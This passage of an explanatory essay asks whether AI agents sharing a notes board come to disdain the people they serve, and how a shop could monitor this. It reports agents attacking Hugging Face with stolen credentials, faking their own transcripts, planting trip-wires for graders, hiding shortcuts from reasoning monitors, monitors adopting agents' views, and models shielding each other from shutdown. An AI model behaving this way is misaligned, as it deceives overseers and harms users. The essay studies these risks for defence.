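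The largest effect, for Sonnet, had a Cohen's d of -0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers vary. Researchers generally consider 0.6 medium to large. A shift of a few per cent probably produced an effect of that size because the agents' answers varied very little. If the shift was 5% of the six-point range from 1 to 7, or 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only half a point. With so little variation, a shift can be clear in the averages and still be too small for anyone to notice in a single agent.

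Neither a rude manager nor unfair pay made a large difference. This fits Lipsky, who blamed the conditions of work rather than anyone's manners, better than it fits the idea that agents take offence. But the overworked agents had longer conversations, repeated more work and got useless feedback, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. For example, five rounds of revision with sensible comments might have had no effect.

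### What the overworked agents passed on

In a smaller and more preliminary follow-up, Hall and colleagues asked agents to write a short note for a future instance of themselves working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. One Gemini agent advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did only the easy version of the job. On average, those that read notes from overworked agents had less faith in the system than those that read notes from agents that had done easy work.

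So an attitude can outlast a session if an agent writes it down, much as hospital chart notes influenced doctors' views of a patient they had never met. The new agents could see that their own job was easy, just as Jacobs and Campbell's newcomers could look at the light for themselves, but the earlier notes still influenced the agents.

However, the researchers passed the attitude on only once, and they asked the agent for the most important things it had "noticed, learned, or realized", which invites reflection. A refund agent that must leave a useful note for the next shift might mention only a practical problem, such as a broken address form.

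Another reason for caution is that the agents may have been playing a role. A commenter on the article argued that the models had recognised a familiar story, the frustrated worker with a bad boss, and completed it. Hall, Imas and Nguyen largely accept this, but reply that a persona could still affect an agent's decisions about insurance claims or job applications. That is plausible, and they say they plan to test it.

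The survey is also a weak measure. An agent can agree that society needs restructuring without refusing work or treating anyone worse. Some agents' writing suggests they knew they were in a study. An agent that receives a questionnaire about capitalism just after its summary was rejected six times for no reason can probably guess what the researchers are looking for. It might give the answer they seem to want or hide its reaction.

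The complaints were also about managers and the system, not clients. In the refund shop, they would count as low regard for the operator, which doesn't necessarily hurt callers.

### What agents keep from their reading

The follow-up asked agents to write notes. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also keep information they merely come across. They built a private copy of Moltbook and let OpenClaw agents browse it in the background, as agents do on the real site. Some posts contained false information about software security, investments or academic references. Later, a user asked the agent for help with one of these subjects.

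The false posts could influence the agent because OpenClaw ran its background reading in the same session as its conversation with the user. Within that session, the posts misled the agent up to 61% of the time. Ordinary saving copied the false information into long-term memory up to 91% of the time, and that information affected answers in a new session up to 76% of the time. The user never saw the posts, and by the new session the agent's memory might not show where the claim had come from, so the agent could present a stranger's claim as fact.

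Apparent agreement among other agents had more influence than the other signs that a post was credible. This is a concern for the shop, where a label that several agents have repeated would look well established. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed the false posts with harmless ones.

These percentages are the highest the researchers found, and they come from a version of OpenClaw released in January 2026. More importantly, the posts contained false facts. An agent has more reason to remember a version number it needs than to remember that somebody finds customers annoying. But many unfair remarks about clients look like facts, and an agent might well save a claim like "Most refund callers have already used the product" as helpful background.

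These results weaken an argument that sceptics could make about Moltbook, that whatever an agent picks up on the forum disappears before it next serves anyone. Planted facts sometimes persist, though nobody has yet shown that contempt does.

### Posts that become training text

Deleting an agent's memory wouldn't remove an attitude its model had learned in training. Moltbook is public, so companies that collect text from the web may train their next models on its posts. *The Moltbook Files* tested the possible effects by training Qwen2.5-14B on about 232,000 posts.

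The model became less truthful. Its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1%, depending on how heavily it was trained. Training it instead on the same number of Reddit posts lowered the score to about 21%. Alignment scores also dropped in some versions of the model, but this happened after either kind of training, and the scores varied a great deal.

Given the Reddit comparison, the best guess is that training a model on many social media posts harms it, whether agents or people wrote them. The experiment didn't measure whether the model thought less of people afterwards, which would be more relevant here. It also trained the model only on forum posts, whereas companies would mix them with a vast amount of other text.

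### How agents treat people

No published experiment appears to have shown agents their peers' complaints about clients and then measured how well the agents served those clients, for example by the refunds they paid, the effort they made or the lies they told. The experiment on hospital chart notes did something similar with doctors.

The closest evidence comes from a study of favouritism, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 64 agents into two arbitrary groups, as psychologists have done with people since the 1970s. An agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from favouring the first recipient to favouring the second, with roughly fair splits in the middle.

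When everyone was an agent, the agents favoured their own group even though they had no reason to. When the researchers told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans, the favouritism disappeared.

This is partly reassuring, because if agents naturally saw humans as a rival group, the bias ought to have shown up here. But the agents held back only when they believed the others were human, and the bias could return when they weren't sure. Agents that handle refunds often won't be sure whether a caller is a person or a personal AI assistant calling for its owner, and they might treat the assistant's call less generously.

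The experiment used points, so the result may not carry over to decisions about real refunds. Agents may also behave better than usual when they read the word "human" in an experiment about fairness. They hadn't read any complaints about people beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether such talk from peers would weaken their restraint.

Jeong and colleagues measured how agents worked after being persuaded on topics that had nothing to do with clients. They argued an agent out of its position on a topic such as climate engineering, then gave it an unrelated job, such as finding out how to help a friend quit smoking. In web research, the persuaded agents took 56% longer than a baseline and visited 16.3% more websites. In coding, they finished faster but made larger revisions.

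An earlier conversation can therefore change how an agent works on something else. But it didn't make these agents lazy, at least in web research, where they seem to have done more work. The researchers didn't establish whether the friend would have got better advice. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, with five web research topics and five coding problems.

They also found that agents that were easier to persuade didn't reliably change their working habits more, which may matter more for the refund shop. What an agent said after a conversation was a poor guide to how much its conduct would change. Waddington thought roughly the same about police officers' talk in the canteen. If this also holds for contempt, counting rude notes won't reveal which agents are treating callers badly.

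Agents can act on what their peers write. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out assignments they took from a message board. But those messages helped them with their own tasks. A sour remark about callers doesn't help an agent with its task unless it also suggests a way to meet the six-minute target.

### Harm from gossip alone

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue in their 2025 paper "AI Gossip" that agents could hurt people by talking about them. They think a chatbot gossips if it passes on an unflattering judgment about someone who isn't there, even if it has no feelings and means no harm. They worry most about gossip between bots. A person may doubt a wild story about a neighbour or feel embarrassed to repeat it. Bots may have no such hesitation, so a story could grow as it passes between them, and the person it concerns might never hear it.

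Their main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist who wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Afterwards, chatbots from other companies also described him in hostile terms. He suspected that they had picked this up from the many articles about the episode. If he was right, the case shows how several models can learn hostility toward someone from text that people wrote, but it doesn't show that the models passed it to each other.

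The argument doesn't depend on whether an agent's contempt is real or lasting. Suppose a customer returns two faulty kettles in a month, and a refund agent writes on the board that she "always wants her money back". The shop's sales agent reads the note and stops offering her discounts. It bears her no ill will and is polite when she rings, but she pays £8 more for her next kettle than her neighbour does and has no reason to ask why.

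## How to watch a group of deployed agents for declining regard

The customer who pays £8 more for her kettle than her neighbour can't see the difference, but the shop can, because it records every price and refund. It also keeps the notes board and the agents' written reasoning. It would need to check all three, since what agents say, how they reason and how they treat customers can change separately.

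The shop would also need a baseline record of how its agents write, reason and pay refunds before it gives them a shared board. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether an attitude spread on the board or the agents already had it.

### Labels and first replies

Labels on the board are probably more worth counting than insults. A label like "time-wasters" can affect how agents treat people no agent has spoken to yet, while a note like "The man who rang at ten swore at me" is about one person and matters little by tomorrow. Each week the shop could count the notes that generalise about a type of client, how many of those mention a case someone could check, and how many agents wrote them, since a few may be writing most of them.

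The shop should also count first replies, because an early objection made later ones more likely at the school lunch tables that Eder and Enke studied. If colleagues questioned six of 20 labels in January and only one of 20 in March, the group may have become more accepting of them, even though the number of labels stayed the same. (With numbers this small, it could also be chance.)

Finding such notes on a busy board requires a program, but when the notes are rare, most of the messages it flags can be harmless. The Hugging Face agents exchanged about 70,000 messages. If 0.1% of them, or 70, were hostile to clients, a classifier that catches 90% of hostile messages would find 63. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 69,930, that would add 699 false alarms, and only 63 of its 762 flags, or about 8%, would be right.

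The raw count of flags would be nearly eleven times the number of hostile messages. The shop could subtract the expected false alarms, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would greatly change the result. If the true rate were 1.1% and the shop assumed 1%, it would estimate about 149 hostile messages instead of 70.

The flags are still useful as a first filter. A person who spent a minute on each could read all 762 in under 13 hours, instead of reading 70,000 messages. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be better, since nearly half of its flags would be right.

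Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* describes running automated raters on a model's reasoning and answers for 50,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and warns that many of the cases they flagged were probably false positives.

### What it cost to read the Hugging Face messages

Wijk and colleagues estimate that METR's investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models in six days. OpenAI provided the credits free. They covered the 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although the credits also paid for other analysis. A refund call is far shorter, so the shop would pay much less for each one, but it has thousands of them.

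The results were unreliable despite the expense. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. Another search looked for "trip-wires", messages that agents had set up to go off when the scoring program read their answers. It returned 351 hits, most of which the investigators expect were false. Their classifier also confused two kinds of tampering so often that they merged the categories. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two datasets.

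Some agents had learned to fake their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the machine ran another or returned a made-up result. A search found 96 transcripts with clear signs of this but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. The examples the investigators found were small tests, but the shop would still be wise to take its refund figures from the bank rather than from the agents' notes.

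AI monitors may also accept the outlook of the agents they monitor. One of the Hugging Face agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up didn't make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the code. A monitor for the refund shop could likewise accept "time-wasters" as a fair summary because everyone on the board uses it. The shop could check for this by planting some unfair notes in a copy of the board and seeing how many the monitor reports.

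A monitor can also miss activity because it lacks the right records. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and in their final set of transcripts they found the exact action behind 93. In the smaller set they had earlier, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, and a more thorough search by OpenAI found six. The shop could run the same test on 100 notes from its board. If it can't trace many of them, somebody is writing from a place the shop doesn't record.

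### Reasoning about the caller

To measure how much weight agents give to callers, the shop could borrow a method from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared agents working alone with agents in teams. A language model read each transcript and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the agent tested the whole system, whether it noticed a harmful result, whether it tried to fix the problem, whether it passed responsibility to someone else, and whether it explained the harm away. The model had to quote the transcript to support every yes.

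When a caller has gone four days without a working fridge, reviewers should first record whether the agent's reasoning mentions this. If it does, they should also record whether the agent speeds up the claim, leaves the matter to the delivery team, decides that she should have kept the box, or ignores the problem. It would be worrying if more agents decided that callers had only themselves to blame, since the casualty doctors Jeffery studied thought much the same of the patients they called "rubbish". Reviewers shouldn't know which agents had read the board, or they may find what they expect.

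But an agent may not write down what influenced it. Guan, Wang and colleagues say in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning has worked well for catching misbehaviour, but that it could become less effective with larger models or changes in training. There are already signs of this. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, found that the model's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had.

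If the shop switched to such a model, unkind reasoning about callers might disappear from the transcripts even though the callers fared no better. The shop would need a new baseline every time it changed models. It could also look for published results on how much a model's reasoning reveals. In 2025, about forty researchers asked developers to report these results, according to TNW (2026).

### The same request, twice

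The most direct test is to give the same requests to fresh copies of the agent that have never seen the board and to copies that have read it. Both groups should have the same model, instructions and tools. The shop can use old claims whose correct outcome it knows, and decide beforehand what counts as poor service, such as refusing a valid claim or asking for a second photograph without a reason.

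A third group would help explain any difference. Its agents would read the same board with the remarks about callers removed. If they also gave worse service, the cause might be the extra text or the notes about couriers rather than the word "time-wasters".

The test needs a lot of requests. Suppose fresh copies give poor service in 20% of cases, and the shop wants to know whether the board raises this to 25%. A standard formula gives the number of requests in each group:

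n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding an effect when the board has none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the rise if it is real. The result is about 1,090 requests in each group.

Smaller changes take far more requests to detect. A rise from 20% to 22%, for example, would take about 6,500 in each group. The fall imagined earlier for the refund shop, from 90 valid claims paid in every 100 to 75, would take fewer than 100. A shop that tests 100 claims and finds no change has ruled out a very large fall, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

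Sending identical claims to both groups can save work, because both will handle most claims equally well. If the quality of service differed in only 15 of every 100 pairs, about 470 pairs would be enough to detect the rise from 20% to 25%.

If every exposed copy read the same board, the result applies only to that board, and another group of agents might have written kinder posts. A shop that repeats the test every week should also expect two or three false alarms a year, and about half of them would suggest that the board had improved the service.

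Agents might also recognise an old claim as a test and behave better than usual. To avoid this, the shop could hide the board from four of its forty agents during ordinary work, choosing a different four at random each day. If each took 55 refund calls a day, the group without the board would exceed 1,090 calls in five days. Without the board, these agents wouldn't know that the courier in Leeds was late, so the shop would have to tell them some other way.

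### Memory files

An agent may have dozens of files, but the ones its software loads before it serves a client matter most. Reviewers should start with those files, compare each with last week's version, and read the new lines about people.

For each entry in the agents' notes, reviewers can check which cases it came from and whether any caveats were dropped as it was repeated. "Refund callers are mostly time-wasters" might trace back to a note about three callers on one Tuesday. Both are easy to check if every entry has a date, an author and a source.

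Reviewers should also look at praise, even when it sounds harmless. An agent that believes "customers with an account are usually honest" may ask everyone else for more evidence.

When a line looks doubtful, the shop can run the same claims with and without it. If the refunds don't change, the line may just be clutter. This test is quicker than arguing over whether the agent meant it.

### Where each view would start

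People who hold the four views of agents' complaints would check different things first:

| View | What to check first | What would support the view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents come to look down on clients as workers do | Labels for clients who make it harder for agents to meet their targets | Treatment gets worse after a label spreads, mainly for those clients |
| The talk does little harm | Refunds, waiting times and requests for evidence | Notes get ruder but treatment stays the same |
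| The complaints are role play | Instructions and personality files, and who wrote them | The complaints stop when someone rewrites those files |
| Loyalty to other agents is the greater danger | Calls taken while a colleague wants help, and how agents grade each other | Callers do worse only when a colleague stands to gain |

A shop that can run only one check should probably look at how its agents treat callers, since poor treatment costs callers money whichever view is right. The other checks help to find the cause.

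### How watching can backfire

People who know they are being watched may hide things, including things that help their employer. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three students born in China took jobs on the production lines of what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory. Only three people at the plant knew who the students were. The managers had tried to make all work visible, with clear views across floors the length of several football fields and hats whose colours showed each person's job and rank.

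Experienced workers taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, then told them to stop whenever a manager or customer came near. Coloured hats helped the workers see managers coming. One trick for attaching bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as applying them one by one. Lines that used more people than the rules allowed sent the extra workers to a rest area before a visit. A whiteboard on one line showed it meeting its target exactly, hour after hour, and one student suspected that nobody was really counting.

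Output fell when managers watched, because the workers went back to the slower official methods. In a field experiment, Bernstein then gave groups of workers a little more privacy, which led to a lasting improvement in their output.

These workers were hiding good work rather than contempt, so the study is mainly a warning that the shop could lose useful reports. If the engineers delete every negative note about callers, an agent might record that negative notes aren't welcome. Other agents might then stop reporting real problems, such as three claims that used the same photograph of a cracked screen. This could happen even if agents don't fear being told off, because they can still follow a note about what to avoid.

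Training a model to avoid certain words can have a similar effect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run on an unreleased model in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

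For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took roughly 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from roughly 11 to 46. It might have taken more shortcuts even without the penalty, since models often learn to cheat during training. But in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused it to mention them less.

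*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a general argument for why this happens. Suppose that in training an agent gains two points for cutting off a long call and loses ten if a monitor catches it, which happens one time in ten. The agent gains one point on average each time it cuts off a call, so training favours doing so. Training also rewards anything that makes the agent harder to catch. Baum thinks a better monitor would help but wouldn't remove the underlying problem.

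The refund shop doesn't train its model, but its engineers could do something similar by accident if they keep rewriting the agents' instructions until the classifier stops flagging notes. The agents may become kinder, or they may just express the same disdain in politer words that the classifier misses, such as "another customer who found the returns page challenging". The engineers can guard against this by not using one of their measures, such as the test with matched requests, to decide which instructions to keep.

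### A safety lead and a written specification

*Aligning AI Teams* offers the most direct evidence on remedies. In one of its tasks, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less, but no program could do both. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers.

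The teams usually caught fewer cases. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points. With two less capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, it fell by only about one and five points, respectively. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a problem when they noticed one, though they weren't hostile to patients.

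Srinivasan and colleagues then tried changing how the teams worked. A safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. This table shows how much each change improved on an ordinary team, averaged across the models, and how much of the improvement came from agents testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it:

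| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 62% |

The lead and the document worked best together, perhaps because they did different things. The lead got agents to check the program, while the document seems to have made them more cautious from the start. The gain from group chat could have been due to chance. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

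These gains raised spending, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so a program that caught 27 of them would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, even with no needless treatment. A safety lead in the refund shop would probably also cost money, because an agent that overturns doubtful refusals will pay some dishonest claims.

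The remedy worked less well when the teams built a program to recommend news articles. The lead and document together closed most of the gap for four of the five models, all from Anthropic, but only part of it for Claude Opus 4.6. These teams failed because nobody took responsibility, and contempt may need a different remedy. If the lead has read the same board and also thinks refund callers are time-wasters, giving it more authority could make things worse. Models have also protected each other from shutdown in experiments, so a person should check some of the lead's decisions.

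### Changing the board and the work

The shop could also assign an agent to challenge labels early. It might answer "time-wasters" by asking which orders the note was about. The lunch-table recordings are a reason to try this, but peer review had poor results in Srinivasan's teams, so it may not help much. On the Hugging Face board, one agent's veto did stop another from emailing the owner of a private dataset. The main drawback is that colleagues may learn to ignore a challenger that questions every note, including good warnings about fraud.

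Notes could also expire. A note about a late courier is useless after a week, and a generalisation about callers could disappear at the same time unless someone adds new cases to support it. Summaries should keep the original note's expiry date, or an agent that summarises the board every Friday will keep renewing it. The experiments in which notes and false posts affected later sessions are a good reason to limit what agents inherit, though they don't show how much expiry would help. Agents would also lose some useful experience, and might have to rediscover that a certain kettle has a faulty lid.

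Better working conditions might remove the reason for the label. The shop could exempt refund calls from the six-minute target, or fix the order system that asks for the same address twice. The overwork experiment gives some support for this, because repeated rejections without explanation shifted agents' attitudes, while a curt manager made little difference. Refund calls average eleven minutes, so exempting 100 of them would allow 500 minutes beyond the target. That extra agent time may cost less than paying a person to read flagged notes.

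Developers can also write guidance that tells a model not to go along with other agents when they act against the people it serves. This takes little effort, but many of the Hugging Face agents knew they were breaking the rules and carried on. Baum argues that a model may learn to follow such rules only in situations that resemble its safety training. Guidance would be more useful with examples from ordinary work, such as a colleague's note suggesting that agents cut off callers who want refunds. But guidance that makes an agent distrust every request from a colleague will also make it slow to help when the queue is long.

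An obvious step is to give agents a way to report problems to a person. Of the few Hugging Face agents that thought about alerting a human, some saw no easy way to do it. But in Srinivasan's sepsis task, groups still did worse than single agents when programmers were required to report safety concerns to the manager agent. A human might respond differently, but staff would have to spend time on false alarms.

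People don't always use such channels either. The phone factory had a suggestion box on every line, and all stayed empty because the workers found it easier to hide a better method than to explain it to a manager. The refund shop could make reporting a single command that takes an order number and one sentence, and have someone answer within a day. It could then plant an agent that closes claims without reading them and see whether any of the others report it.
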